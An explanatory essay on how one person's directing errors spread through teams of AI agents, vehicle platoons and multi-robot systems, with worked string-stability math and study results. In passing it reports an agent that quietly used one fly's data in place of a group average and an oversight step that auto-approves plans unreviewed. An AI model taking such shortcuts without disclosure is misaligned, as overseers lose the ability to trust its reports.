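# One person directing many automated agents, and how the leader's errors spread

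## What is a leader error when one person directs many agents?

One person sets goals for a group of automated machines or programs, follows their progress and steps in when something goes wrong, while they work out the details and act. Engineers call this supervisory control. Operators of power stations, aircraft and undersea vehicles have worked this way for decades, and by 2026 people were directing teams of AI programs in much the same way.

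The leader is the person who directs the agents. A follower is a machine or program that acts on what it receives from the leader or another follower. A leader error is a mistake in the leader's direction, so the result will be wrong even if every follower does its job properly.

In a hypothetical case, a manager asks a planning agent to move a company's billing system to new software and writes that customers pay in US dollars, when their contracts are in Canadian dollars. The planner splits the job among four coding agents. One copies the old invoices across, one writes the code that charges customers, one designs the new invoice and one writes the tests. All four use US dollars, so the tests check for the wrong currency and pass. This is a shared error, a mistake that reaches several agents from the same source, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

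### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare supervisory control to an office in which a boss gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the boss. A supervisor of machines plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience in order to plan better. A leader error enters during the planning or the instructing. Monitoring and intervening give the leader only limited chances to catch it, because no supervisor of a complex system can be aware of everything that happens in it at once.

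Supervisory control has a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, the machine's computer takes in new information through its own sensors and adjusts what it does, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. In the broad sense, the computer may only turn a general command into detailed actions, without feedback from the world. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which of these is happening. The difference matters a good deal for leader errors, because a follower with its own source of information can check the order against it. A coding agent could find the Canadian dollars if it can open the contracts, but not if it has only its task description.

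One person can also supervise many machines. Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe two control loops for each robot, one between the person and the robot and one between the robot and the world. Attending to one robot means neglecting the others, which limits the fan-out (the number of machines one person can supervise while each performs acceptably). Their analysis assumes that the robots perform independent tasks. That assumption usually doesn't hold for teams of language-model agents, because one agent often works from another's output.

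### Language-model agents and how they pass work on

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as editing a file or running code, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. In the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agent also has written instructions and often a memory. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, stress that a user delegates discretion as well as action to an agent, because the agent chooses how to do the task. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

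Agents pass on work mostly as text, such as a task description, a message or a file. A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where control of the conversation moves to a specialist agent. It contrasts this with a manager agent that calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the reply. Errors can pass between agents in either arrangement.

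Information left out of the written instructions is easily lost. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, a new member of an agent team loads the project's standing instructions and receives a starting prompt from the lead agent, but does not receive the lead's conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. If the manager mentioned Canadian dollars to the planner earlier, the coding agents will know this only if the planner repeats it or they find it themselves.

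### Chain, star and mesh

In a chain, which IMDA calls a sequential pattern, each agent builds on the output of the one before. The manager instructs the first agent and may see nothing until the last one finishes. In the billing job, the wrong currency would pass from the planner to the agent that copies the invoices, then to the agent that writes the charging code, and then to the remaining agents.

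In a star, one central agent (the hub) hands out tasks and collects the results, and the other agents communicate only with it. IMDA calls this the supervisor pattern, though the supervisor here is itself an agent. The manager talks to the hub. If the planner is the hub, all four coding agents receive the wrong currency in one step, from the same sentence.

In a mesh, all the agents exchange messages. The closest of IMDA's patterns is the swarm, in which agents work at the same time and hand off to one another when needed. The manager can join the exchange at almost any point. Claude Code, for example, lets a person message any member of an agent team without going through the lead. The manager can therefore correct a mistake in more places, but a correction sent to the agent that writes the charging code doesn't reach the other three unless the manager or an agent passes it on.

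Real systems mix these structures, and the person may not know which one is running. A Claude Code team has a lead, as in a star, and its members can message each other directly, as in a mesh. If the user has turned on the team feature, the software may form a team when the user expected only subagents, which ordinarily report only to the main agent.

The person's role also depends on how often the work stops for approval. IMDA describes four levels of involvement, from a human who approves every action to one who only observes and perhaps audits the work afterwards. A person who is allowed to review the work may still be unable to do so in practice. Passi and Singh recount a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

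### Four kinds of leader error

A **wrong goal** is a direction to pursue something the leader should not have wanted. For example, the company's real problem may be that invoices go out late because a clerk approves each one by hand. The agents can move the billing system perfectly, and the invoices will still be late. Agents have little to check such an error against because the evidence lies outside their task.

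A **false fact** is a wrong statement about the world inside an otherwise sensible direction. The US dollars are an example. This is probably the easiest of the four errors for a follower to detect, if the follower can look up the truth.

An **omission** is information that the followers needed and the leader left out. Suppose a manager has known for a decade that some older customers pay once a year, and does not think to write it down. The coding agents then charge everyone monthly. Every instruction leaves something out, so it is hard to say exactly which omissions are errors. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory argue about how much to put in its prompts. They conclude that minimal guidance makes it easy for an agent to misread the goal, while maximal guidance makes the user spell out so much that delegating is no longer worthwhile. It is reasonable to count an omission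 as the leader's error when a competent follower could not have been expected to find the missing fact or ask about it.

A **late or outdated order** was right when given or would have been right if given earlier. For example, the manager may send a correction after the new system has charged a thousand customers. The equipment can also cause delay. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) notes that there is often a time delay between the supervisor's computer and the computers that carry out the tasks. Sheridan and Hennessy list controlling too rarely among the typical failures of supervisors, but also controlling too often, which feeds noise into the system and can make it unstable. A leader therefore cannot prevent lateness simply by giving orders constantly.

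Any of the four can be a slip or a mistake. Sheridan and Hennessy define a slip as a failure to do what one intended, and a mistake as an intention that turns out to be inappropriate. The manager may have typed "US" by accident, or may sincerely believe that the contracts are in US dollars. The planner receives the same words in both cases. Asking "Did you mean US dollars?" would probably catch the slip, but it would not catch the mistake, since the manager would answer yes. A question that quotes the contract might catch either.

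### Errors that begin further down

Many failures in a team of agents are not caused by the leader. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, distinguishes misaligned goals from execution errors. An assistant may pursue the wrong goal because it misunderstands the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. In an execution error, the assistant understands the task but carries it out wrongly. IMDA adds a failure specific to teams, in which two agents interpret the same user's intent differently and work toward different goals.

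Passi and Singh report a clear case in which an agent carried out a good instruction badly. The laboratory asked it to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one heavily labeled fly to represent all the others. By chance that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance, and the team discovered the substitution only when it reviewed the steps. The handoff can also cause errors. The lead researcher described how every label can shift by one video frame when data pass between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

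In the billing job, the error is the planner's if the manager wrote "Canadian dollars" and the planner dropped "Canadian". The coding agents would be in the same position as before, but the manager could find the error by comparing the planner's task descriptions with the original order. If the error was the manager's, the two would match. It therefore helps to measure the error at the source separately from the error at each agent. The notation in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) separates them, with one quantity for the discrepancy at the source and others for the discrepancies at each agent's input and output.

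Whether adding agents helps also depends on this distinction. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models a team in which each agent adds a small random deviation. In a chain, these deviations accumulate. In a star or a mesh, combining the outputs of *k* agents partly cancels them, and the error falls by a factor of √*k*. With four agents, the model predicts that a chain's error will be twice that of a star or a mesh, and the measured ratios matched this prediction. The cancellation requires deviations that are at least partly independent. If all four agents were told "US dollars" when the correct currency was Canadian dollars, combining their outputs would not correct the mistake. The links that let agents combine their answers can also spread a mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked errors through chains, stars and meshes, and found that they quickly saturated teams that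 were highly connected or relied on a hub.

### Gain and damping

The gain of a step is the size of an error after the step divided by its size before. A gain above 1 means that the error grows. A gain below 1 means that the step damps it, and a gain of exactly 1 passes it on unchanged. Over several handoffs the gains multiply, so small differences add up quickly. For an error of size 1 and ten handoffs:

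1.2 × 1.2 × … × 1.2 = 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The first error has grown about sixfold, and the second has shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. Engineers study a closely related question in lines of vehicles. They call a line "string stable" if a disturbance does not grow from one vehicle to the next, however long the line.

The meaning of "size" is less obvious with language-model agents. At a rate of 1.40 Canadian dollars to one US dollar, a customer who owes 100 Canadian dollars but is billed 100 US dollars pays 40 Canadian dollars too much. That overcharge stays the same however many agents repeat the mistake, so by this measure the gain is 1. But the number of files that depend on the wrong currency may grow from one task description to four and then thirty, which is a gain far above 1. Both measures are legitimate, since the first measures the harm per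 invoice and the second the amount of repair work. In IMDA's similar example of a cascade, one agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps rely on it to order far too much or too little stock.

Damping requires something that removes error, such as a gate, which is a check at a handoff that can stop or correct a message before the next agent uses it. A single gate that removes nine-tenths of an error more than offsets nine handoffs that each have a gain of 1.2, since 1.2⁹ × 0.1 is about 0.5. But a step that looks like a gate may remove no error. In Claude Code, a team member in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it starts, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The member's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts, but these control whether an agent may edit a file and don't check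 details such as whether the currency in the file is right.

### Following the intention without copying the mistake

One remedy is to have followers correct the leader. In an old argument for this, Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that the wider a supervisor's span of control, the more likely an inappropriate action is to lead to a loss of control, unless subordinates interpret global commands locally. AI developers also expect some interpretation. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wants models to follow the letter and spirit of instructions and to fill in details that the instructions leave open.

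A follower often cannot tell a leader's mistake from a decision. Suppose the agent that writes the charging code finds that a contract is in Canadian dollars, which conflicts with the manager's order. The manager may have made a mistake, or the company may be changing currency as part of the move, which would make the contract out of date. Overriding the order would save the project in the first case and wreck it in the second, and obeying would do the reverse. The agent could ask, but if every agent asks about every discrepancy, the manager ends up doing much of the work the agents were supposed to take over, and the other agents go unattended while the manager answers one. Followers should pass on the leader's intention in full (a gain of 1) and the leader's mistakes only weakly (a gain well below 1), which is difficult because both arrive in the same instruction.

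## When does a leader's disturbance grow along a line of vehicles, and what stops it?

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control while the first one sets the pace. When the leader slows down, the vehicle behind it brakes to keep its distance, then the next one brakes, and so on down the line. Each follower may brake a little harder or a little more gently than the vehicle ahead. Engineers can calculate this change, called the gain, exactly for a given design, but the calculation may or may not have a counterpart for language-model agents.

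Like software agents, the followers usually can't tell a leader's mistake from a decision, because braking by accident looks the same from behind as braking for an obstacle. Engineers therefore call any departure from steady driving a "disturbance", whether or not it is a mistake.

### What string stability means

To find the gain, engineers break a disturbance into regular oscillations of different frequencies. They usually assume that a follower is linear, meaning that a disturbance twice as large produces a response twice as large. An oscillation in the vehicle ahead then makes the follower oscillate at the same frequency, with a larger or smaller swing. The transfer function T describes the follower's response at each frequency ω, in radians per second (ω = 1 means one full swing every 6.3 seconds). Its magnitude, |T|, is the gain. A line of identical vehicles is string stable if |T|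 is at most 1 at every frequency. If the gain is above 1 at any frequency, oscillations at that frequency grow along the line, because the gains multiply from follower to follower.

Vehicles in a real line differ, so the definition needs more care. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons*, distinguish a strong form from a weak one. The strong form requires a gain of at most 1 at every step. The weak form, also known as eventual string stability, allows a disturbance to grow partway along the line if that growth has died out by the end. Suppose four followers have gains of 1.5, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at some frequency. Their swings are 1.5, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.81 times the leader's. This line can meet the weak form even though the second follower swings nearly twice as far as the leader. If the vehicles are identical, the two forms coincide,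 because a gain above 1 at one step recurs at every later step.

Where disturbances enter also matters. Some definitions of string stability consider only the leader's maneuvers, while others allow wind or a slope to push any vehicle. Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, take the broader view and require every vehicle's deviation to stay below a limit that depends on the size of the disturbances but not on the number of vehicles. This requirement is hard to meet because small pushes add up. If every vehicle receives a push of size 1 and also passes on everything that reaches it, the hundredth vehicle may end up with a deviation of 100. If each vehicle passes on only 0.71 of what it receives, the total stays below 3.5 in a line of any length.

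### Why a constant gap makes disturbances grow

Take a simple follower that measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is changing. It tries to keep the gap at a constant number of meters, and its acceleration is:

acceleration = kₚ × (gap error) + kᵥ × (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)

The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired one, and kₚ and kᵥ set how strongly the follower responds to each quantity. Let xᵢ be the distance of vehicle i from where it would be in steady driving. In the notation of transfer functions, multiplying by s stands for taking a rate of change. Acceleration is therefore s²xᵢ, and the rule becomes:

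s²xᵢ = (kᵥs + kₚ)(xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ)

Solving for the ratio of xᵢ to xᵢ₋₁ gives the transfer function:

T(s) = (kᵥs + kₚ) / (s² + kᵥs + kₚ)

To get the gain at frequency ω, set s = jω, where j is the square root of −1:

|T|² = (kₚ² + kᵥ²ω²) / ((kₚ − ω²)² + kᵥ²ω²)

The term kᵥ²ω² appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so |T| is above 1 whenever kₚ² is larger than (kₚ − ω²)². This happens at every frequency below √(2kₚ).

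With kₚ = kᵥ = 1 and ω = 1, the gain is √2, or about 1.41. After ten followers, the oscillation is 32 times its original size. If the leader's speed varied by 1 km/h either way, the tenth follower's speed would vary by 32 km/h either way, if its engine and brakes allowed it.

Responding more strongly to relative speed slows the growth but doesn't make the line string stable. Raising kᵥ to 3 lowers the gain at the same frequency to about 1.05. The oscillation then grows only 1.7-fold over ten followers, which is tolerable, but 194-fold over a hundred.

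Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that this is not a peculiarity of one simple rule. If the vehicles are alike and each keeps a constant gap using only its distance from the vehicle ahead, every linear controller amplifies some disturbances. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any such follower whose own motion is stable:

∫₀^∞ ln|T(jω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0

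The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the follower damps a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one. A vehicle's mass prevents it from reproducing very rapid shaking, so the logarithm is negative at high frequencies. For the integral to be zero or more, the logarithm has to be positive at other frequencies. A designer can shift the amplification to different frequencies or spread it thinly over many of them, but can't eliminate it.

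In Seiler and colleagues' example, which includes engine lag, the gain peaked at 1.21 for oscillations of about 0.93 radians per second. When the simulated leader accelerated from rest to 20 meters per second, the vehicles at the back had the largest gap errors. They also tried having each vehicle respond equally to its neighbors ahead and behind. Without a correction for lasting errors, that design fails too, because its sensitivity to disturbances grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of followers.

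### Time headway

The usual remedy is time headway, a following distance set in seconds. The desired gap is now a fixed distance plus h times the follower's own speed, so the gap widens as the follower speeds up. The acceleration rule is otherwise unchanged, but the gap error now includes the follower's speed, and this adds a term to the denominator:

T(s) = (kᵥs + kₚ) / (s² + (kᵥ + kₚh)s + kₚ)

Comparing the numerator with the denominator as before, the gain stays at or below 1 at every frequency exactly when:

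kₚh² + 2kᵥh ≥ 2

With kₚ = kᵥ = 1, this requires a headway of at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73 seconds. At h = 1 the gain at ω = 1 falls from 1.41 to 0.71, and ten followers reduce the oscillation to about 3% of its original size.

Besselink and Johansson explain the effect as filtering. A follower that keeps its headway perfectly moves like a smoothed copy of the vehicle ahead. The worked example with h = 1 is such a filter, since T simplifies to 1/(1 + s). Smoothing removes fast changes and leaves slow ones, so a brief tap on the brakes hardly reaches the tenth vehicle. But if the leader settles at a speed 20 km/h too high, every follower eventually drives 20 km/h too fast, because T equals 1 at zero frequency. For this reason, *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) requires only that disturbances not grow, rather than that they shrink.

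Time headway comes close to separating the leader's intentions from the leader's mistakes, because it passes on lasting changes in speed and suppresses brief ones. This works well when the leader's foot slips, but not at all when the leader has misread the speed limit, because that mistake produces a lasting change.

Followers can also have trouble when the leader has made no mistake. Besselink and Johansson describe a line of heavy trucks climbing a hill, where the lead truck slows down because its engine can't hold the speed. Followers that keep a constant gap or a constant headway change speed at different places on the road, so a truck may have to speed up while it is still climbing. In their alternative, each truck passes every point on the road a fixed time after the truck ahead and at the same speed. The controller then damps only departures from this shared speed profile, not the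 intended changes in speed. A mistake in the profile itself would presumably still reach every truck.

Headway spreads vehicles out, but the point of a platoon is to drive close together. At 30 meters per second, a headway of one second adds 30 meters to every gap. Besselink and Johansson cite experiments in which heavy vehicles saved up to 10% of their fuel by following closely.

Headway alone also fails in the harder case where disturbances push every vehicle. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) proves that headway with an ordinary linear controller can bound the effect of a single disturbance but not the combined effect of many. The problem is again near zero frequency, where followers pass on lasting pushes almost undiminished, so the pushes accumulate. The paper solves this by adding integral control, which sums the gap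 error over time and keeps increasing the response until the error disappears. *String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances* (Fróes Silva, Donaire and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea for a platoon that reaches a slope, which would otherwise leave a permanent error in the vehicles' positions.

### Sending the leader's position to everyone

A platoon can keep its short, constant gaps if the lead vehicle transmits its position to all the followers by radio. In the version Seiler and colleagues analyze, each follower responds to its gap error and to its distance from its assigned place behind the leader. Weighting the two equally halves the gain from one gap error to the next, which lowers the peak from 1.21 to 0.605. Ten such steps leave less than 1% of the original gap error.

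If followers relied on the leader's position alone, gap errors would not propagate, but a follower would ignore the vehicle directly ahead even if it braked because of a burst tire. Seiler and colleagues present the mixture of the two signals as a compromise between stopping propagation and avoiding collisions with the vehicle ahead.

In a long line, the leader's signal may arrive late or not at all. Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022), in *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, therefore study followers that receive messages from the r vehicles directly ahead. They prove that, for n followers, the largest gap error has an upper bound proportional to √(n/r), with n/r rounded up. For 100 followers, this factor is 10 when r = 1, 5 when r = 4 and 2 when r = 25. A longer range lowers the bound, but with diminishing returns. The analysis assumes that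 messages arrive without delay.

Mudhangulla and Anubi (2026), in *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols*, conclude more optimistically that messages from just two vehicles ahead are enough for string stability. This is probably too strong, because they test the gain of each link separately, while a follower adds several links together. Suppose the follower with kₚ = kᵥ = 1 and a constant gap splits its response equally between the two vehicles ahead. At ω = 1 each link has a gain of 0.71, which passes the test, but with both links added, the disturbance still grows by a factor of about 1.23 per vehicle. Over ten vehicles that is roughly eightfold, much less than the earlier 32-fold. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that a limited communication range can't guarantee string stability at a constant gap.

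Vehicles beyond the leader's range could work out their distance from it if each vehicle added its own gap to the total it received and passed the result on. Farnam and Sarlette point out that this works only if communication is perfect. They prove that no linear design of this kind is string stable with an imperfect channel, a constant gap and a single signal passed to the next vehicle.

### When the broadcast is wrong

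The broadcast that suppresses the leader's jolts also gives a false position a direct route to every follower. Suppose that followers give equal weight to the gap and the broadcast, and that the broadcast places the leader b meters ahead of its true position. Once the line settles down, each follower balances the two signals. If yᵢ is how far follower i sits ahead of its proper place, the balance gives:

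yᵢ = (yᵢ₋₁ + b) / 2, with y₀ = 0

The followers shift forward by b/2, 3b/4, 7b/8 and so on, approaching b. With b = 4 meters and a desired gap of 5 meters, the first three gaps shrink to 3, 4 and 4.5 meters. Each gap error is half the one before it, so by the usual measure the line damps the error very well. But the vehicles at the back are nearly 4 meters ahead of where they should be.

The error is also harder to notice further back. The first follower's radar shows a gap 2 meters too short while the radio signal directs it to move forward, an obvious conflict. For the tenth follower, the two signals disagree by less than a centimeter because the vehicle ahead already has almost the same position error.

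Giving the broadcast less weight only slows the process. If it counts for a quarter of the response, the first three shifts are 1, 1.75 and about 2.3 meters, and later shifts still approach 4 meters. The followers in this model never check the broadcast; they only average it with the positions of neighbors that have also averaged it.

The constant offset is the simplest case. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* considers an attacker who falsifies the data, and bounds the extra acceleration that reaches the line when errors in the followers' estimates never die away. A platoon can also respond by ignoring messages that look suspicious. But *A Communication Security Game on Switched Systems for Autonomous Vehicle Platoons* (2021) notes that cruise control based on sensors alone, with a constant gap, can keep each vehicle stable but not the string.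 A platoon that rejects a false broadcast and keeps its short gaps therefore goes back to amplifying real disturbances. To avoid this, it would have to widen its gaps at the same moment, which requires room on the road.

### Steering and mesh stability

Sideways errors can also grow along the line when vehicles round a curve or avoid an obstacle. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) describes a line in which each vehicle blocks the view of the one behind, so a follower detects an obstacle late and the delay accumulates down the line. One remedy is for the lead vehicle to plan a path for the whole platoon, but this links the vehicles' steering, so one vehicle's sideways error can pass to the next.

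A platoon is mesh stable if it damps disturbances both lengthwise and sideways. (The term has nothing to do with the mesh structure of agent teams.) Qiu and colleagues look for followers that achieve this in the strong sense while keeping a constant distance. Each follower uses its own sensors and also receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio:

acceleration = α × (gap error) + β × (relative speed) + γ × (acceleration of the vehicle ahead)

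If all followers use the same α, β and γ, only γ = 1 avoids amplification. The transfer function is then exactly 1, so every gap error travels down the line unchanged and there is no margin for imperfection. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each follower different settings. If α = 1 and γ = 0.5 throughout, for example, their theorem requires β² to rise by at least 1 from each follower to the next. Starting from β = 1.6, the ninth follower needs a value of about 3.2 and the hundredth about 10. Each vehicle's settings must therefore fit its place in the line, and vehicles near the back must respond more sharply than those near the front. Identical settings are enough for steering, because sideways errors follow different equations.

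The theorem is better evidence than the accompanying simulation. Qiu and colleagues simulated nine followers with α falling from 1 to 0.2, but their condition rules out a falling α for the constant γ they used. Under their formula, a very slow gap error would grow fivefold from the first follower to the last.

The theorem also covers only gap errors, not speeds. With α = 1, β = 1.6 and γ = 0.5, the first follower's speed still swings about 10% more than the leader's when ω is near 0.7. Whether a line damps a disturbance can therefore depend on whether one measures gap errors or speeds.

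### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control, now common on ordinary cars, keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. It normally uses a time headway, so it could be string stable. If it isn't, a small slowdown can grow into a traffic jam with no visible cause. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and found that none was string stable.

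Each test car followed a lead car that changed speed according to a script. In some runs the lead car held each new speed for 30 seconds or more, and in others it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds and then returned to its earlier speed. Satellite receivers recorded the positions and speeds of both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving. The manufacturers' software is secret, so Gunter and colleagues fitted a model to the measurements, using the headway rule given earlier with a sensing delay of up to one second. They fitted each car at its shortest and longest following settings, and all 14 fitted models were string unstable.

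The fitted values can go straight into the condition kₚh² + 2kᵥh ≥ 2, leaving out the delay:

| Car | Headway at closest setting (s) | kₚh² + 2kᵥh | Headway at longest setting (s) | kₚh² + 2kᵥh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.59 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.99 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.85 | 0.89 |
| E | 1.13 | 0.44 | 1.79 | 0.68 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
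| G | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.76 | 0.60 |

No car gets even halfway to 2. Several have headways well above the 0.73 seconds that was enough in the worked example, but they respond much more gently than that example's follower did. With car A's response at the closest setting, the condition would require a headway of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.82. At the longest setting, the same car responds even more gently and would need about 5 seconds. Choosing a longer gap therefore gives less protection than the gap alone would suggest.

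Gunter and colleagues then tested a line of seven real cars of type A, all at the closest setting, behind an automated lead vehicle traveling at 50 mph. The leader slowed quickly to 44 mph, and each car braked more than the one ahead. The last car had slowed by 25 mph when it fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control and the system handed control back to the driver. The disturbance grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average gain of about 1.23 per follower, and might have grown further if the system had stayed on. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to a little under 34 mph, so the models may understate the problem.

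The other models never drove in a line of their own kind and were compared in simulations. With car F at its closest setting, the cruise control dropped out in lines longer than four vehicles. Car C, a hybrid, had no dropout in lines of up to 15 vehicles, but longer lines failed with every model. In most cars the disturbance grew more slowly at the longest setting, but in C and E the setting made almost no difference. Some simulated lines ended in a collision, though Gunter and colleagues caution that the simulations left out the emergency braking that real cars have.

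Gunter and colleagues tested 2018 cars and did not compare them with human drivers, who also create jams from nothing. The study therefore doesn't show that the cars are worse, and it says that cruise control could still perform better. The tests do show that a known remedy may be missing from products that appear to include it, because the cars kept the headway but the rest of their response was too weak for it to work.

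### When a human driver leads

In Gunter and colleagues' two-car tests, a driver changed speed by pressing the cruise control's buttons on a schedule. In the eight-vehicle run, a computer drove the lead vehicle so that it would brake precisely. The experiments therefore show how followers respond to a given disturbance, but they tell us very little about the disturbances that people produce.

Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues (2026), in *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays*, study a line with a human driver in front and automated followers behind. Each follower keeps a time headway and also receives the intended acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio, after a random delay. They call the line string stable if, on average over the delays, the energy of each follower's control signal is no greater than that of the vehicle ahead. (The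 energy is the square of the signal, added up over time.)

Earlier methods required every delay to stay below a worst-case limit. Aguilera and colleagues prove that occasional longer delays are acceptable if most are short. In their example, the headway is 0.6 seconds and at most 0.2 seconds pass between transmissions. The line passes their test if the average of tan(6.58v) is at most about 0.26, where v is the delay in seconds. A constant delay of up to about 39 milliseconds passes. If nine messages in ten take 10 milliseconds and the tenth takes 100, the average is about 0.14 and the line still passes. If every message takes 100 milliseconds, the average is 0.77 and the proof no longer applies, though the line might still be stable.

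This is a proof supported by simulation, with no road data and no model of a driver. The equations represent the human only as an acceleration, and the result holds for any leader whose control signal has finite energy, whether a careful driver, a distracted one or a computer, so it can be used without predicting what the driver will do. But it doesn't show how often human leaders produce oscillations in the range that a particular line amplifies, or whether drivers change their behavior when they know that a row of vehicles is copying them.

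String stability offers limited protection when a human leader reacts late and brakes very hard, because the calculations assume that each follower can brake as hard as its formula requires. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) warns that a platoon may damp small speed disturbances and still become unsafe during hard braking. If the formula requires more braking than a heavily loaded truck can deliver, the truck closes in on the vehicle ahead, whatever its calculated gain. A driver who notices an obstacle two seconds late can therefore cause a collision even in a string-stable line.

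## How many machines can one person supervise?

The driver at the front of a platoon directs every follower at once by driving, but a person who supervises separate robots usually attends to them one at a time. An order can come too late because the person was busy with another robot or hadn't noticed that this one needed help. Both become more likely as the number of robots grows, so researchers have tried to calculate how many robots one person can handle before the robots' work suffers.

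### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how a robot's performance declines once its supervisor looks away. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two quantities that matter. Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long, on average, the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. The fan-out, or the number of robots one person can manage, is then:

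fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works acceptably on its own for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. During those 10 minutes, the person can attend to five other robots for 2 minutes each, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. If a robot stands still while the person instructs it, five of the six are working at any moment.

Six is an upper limit, because six robots would keep the person busy for the whole 12-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard the person should have four delivery robots, which take up 67% of the cycle, rather than five, which would take up 83%.

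The fan-out also depends on the threshold. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. A robot that needed a new instruction at each intersection had almost stopped making progress. A supervisor can therefore leave the first robot alone for 30 seconds only if 40% is good enough.

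Greater autonomy doesn't always raise the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work for a long time once its supervisor has described its world in formal logic. If this approach tripled the delivery robot's neglect time to 30 minutes but raised its interaction time to 10, the fan-out would fall from six to four. They also point out that simply slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time, because it takes longer to get into trouble.

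### What happened when people had more robots than they could use

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave people 18 simulated robots and a maze with 10 hidden targets. They counted the moving robots at regular intervals and took the average as the fan-out. Eight people took part in each test. They competed for prize money because earlier volunteers, who were paid a flat amount, had often made little effort. The table shows the average number of active robots.

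| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The fan-out ranged from about one to nine, even though the controls were the same throughout. It rose with better robots and an easier maze, and fell when the screen was too small to show the whole maze. It also fell from 4.4 to 1.6 when the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, because they reached the next obstacle sooner.

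Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a supervisor, by placing a robot in a random spot and waiting for it to get stuck. The figures were too high, since in practice people stepped in earlier, either because they could see a dead end ahead or because they didn't trust the robot to sort out small problems.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. In the speed test, the estimated effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter as the number of active bouncing robots fell. Olsen and Wood suggest that a person with fewer robots spends less time deciding which one to help and remembering what it was doing. An interaction time measured with a single robot will therefore be too short for a team, and the formula will give too high a fan-out.

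### The assumption that robots are independent

The formula applies to robots with independent tasks. Crandall and colleagues define independence strictly, to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's.

They also tested what happens when the first condition fails. They measured neglect and interaction times with one group of 13 people, then used them to predict how quickly 24 other people, each directing three robots, would complete a search in which any robot could collect any target. Most predictions were close, but in complex mazes people with the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. These participants had stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored any robot whose area had no target.

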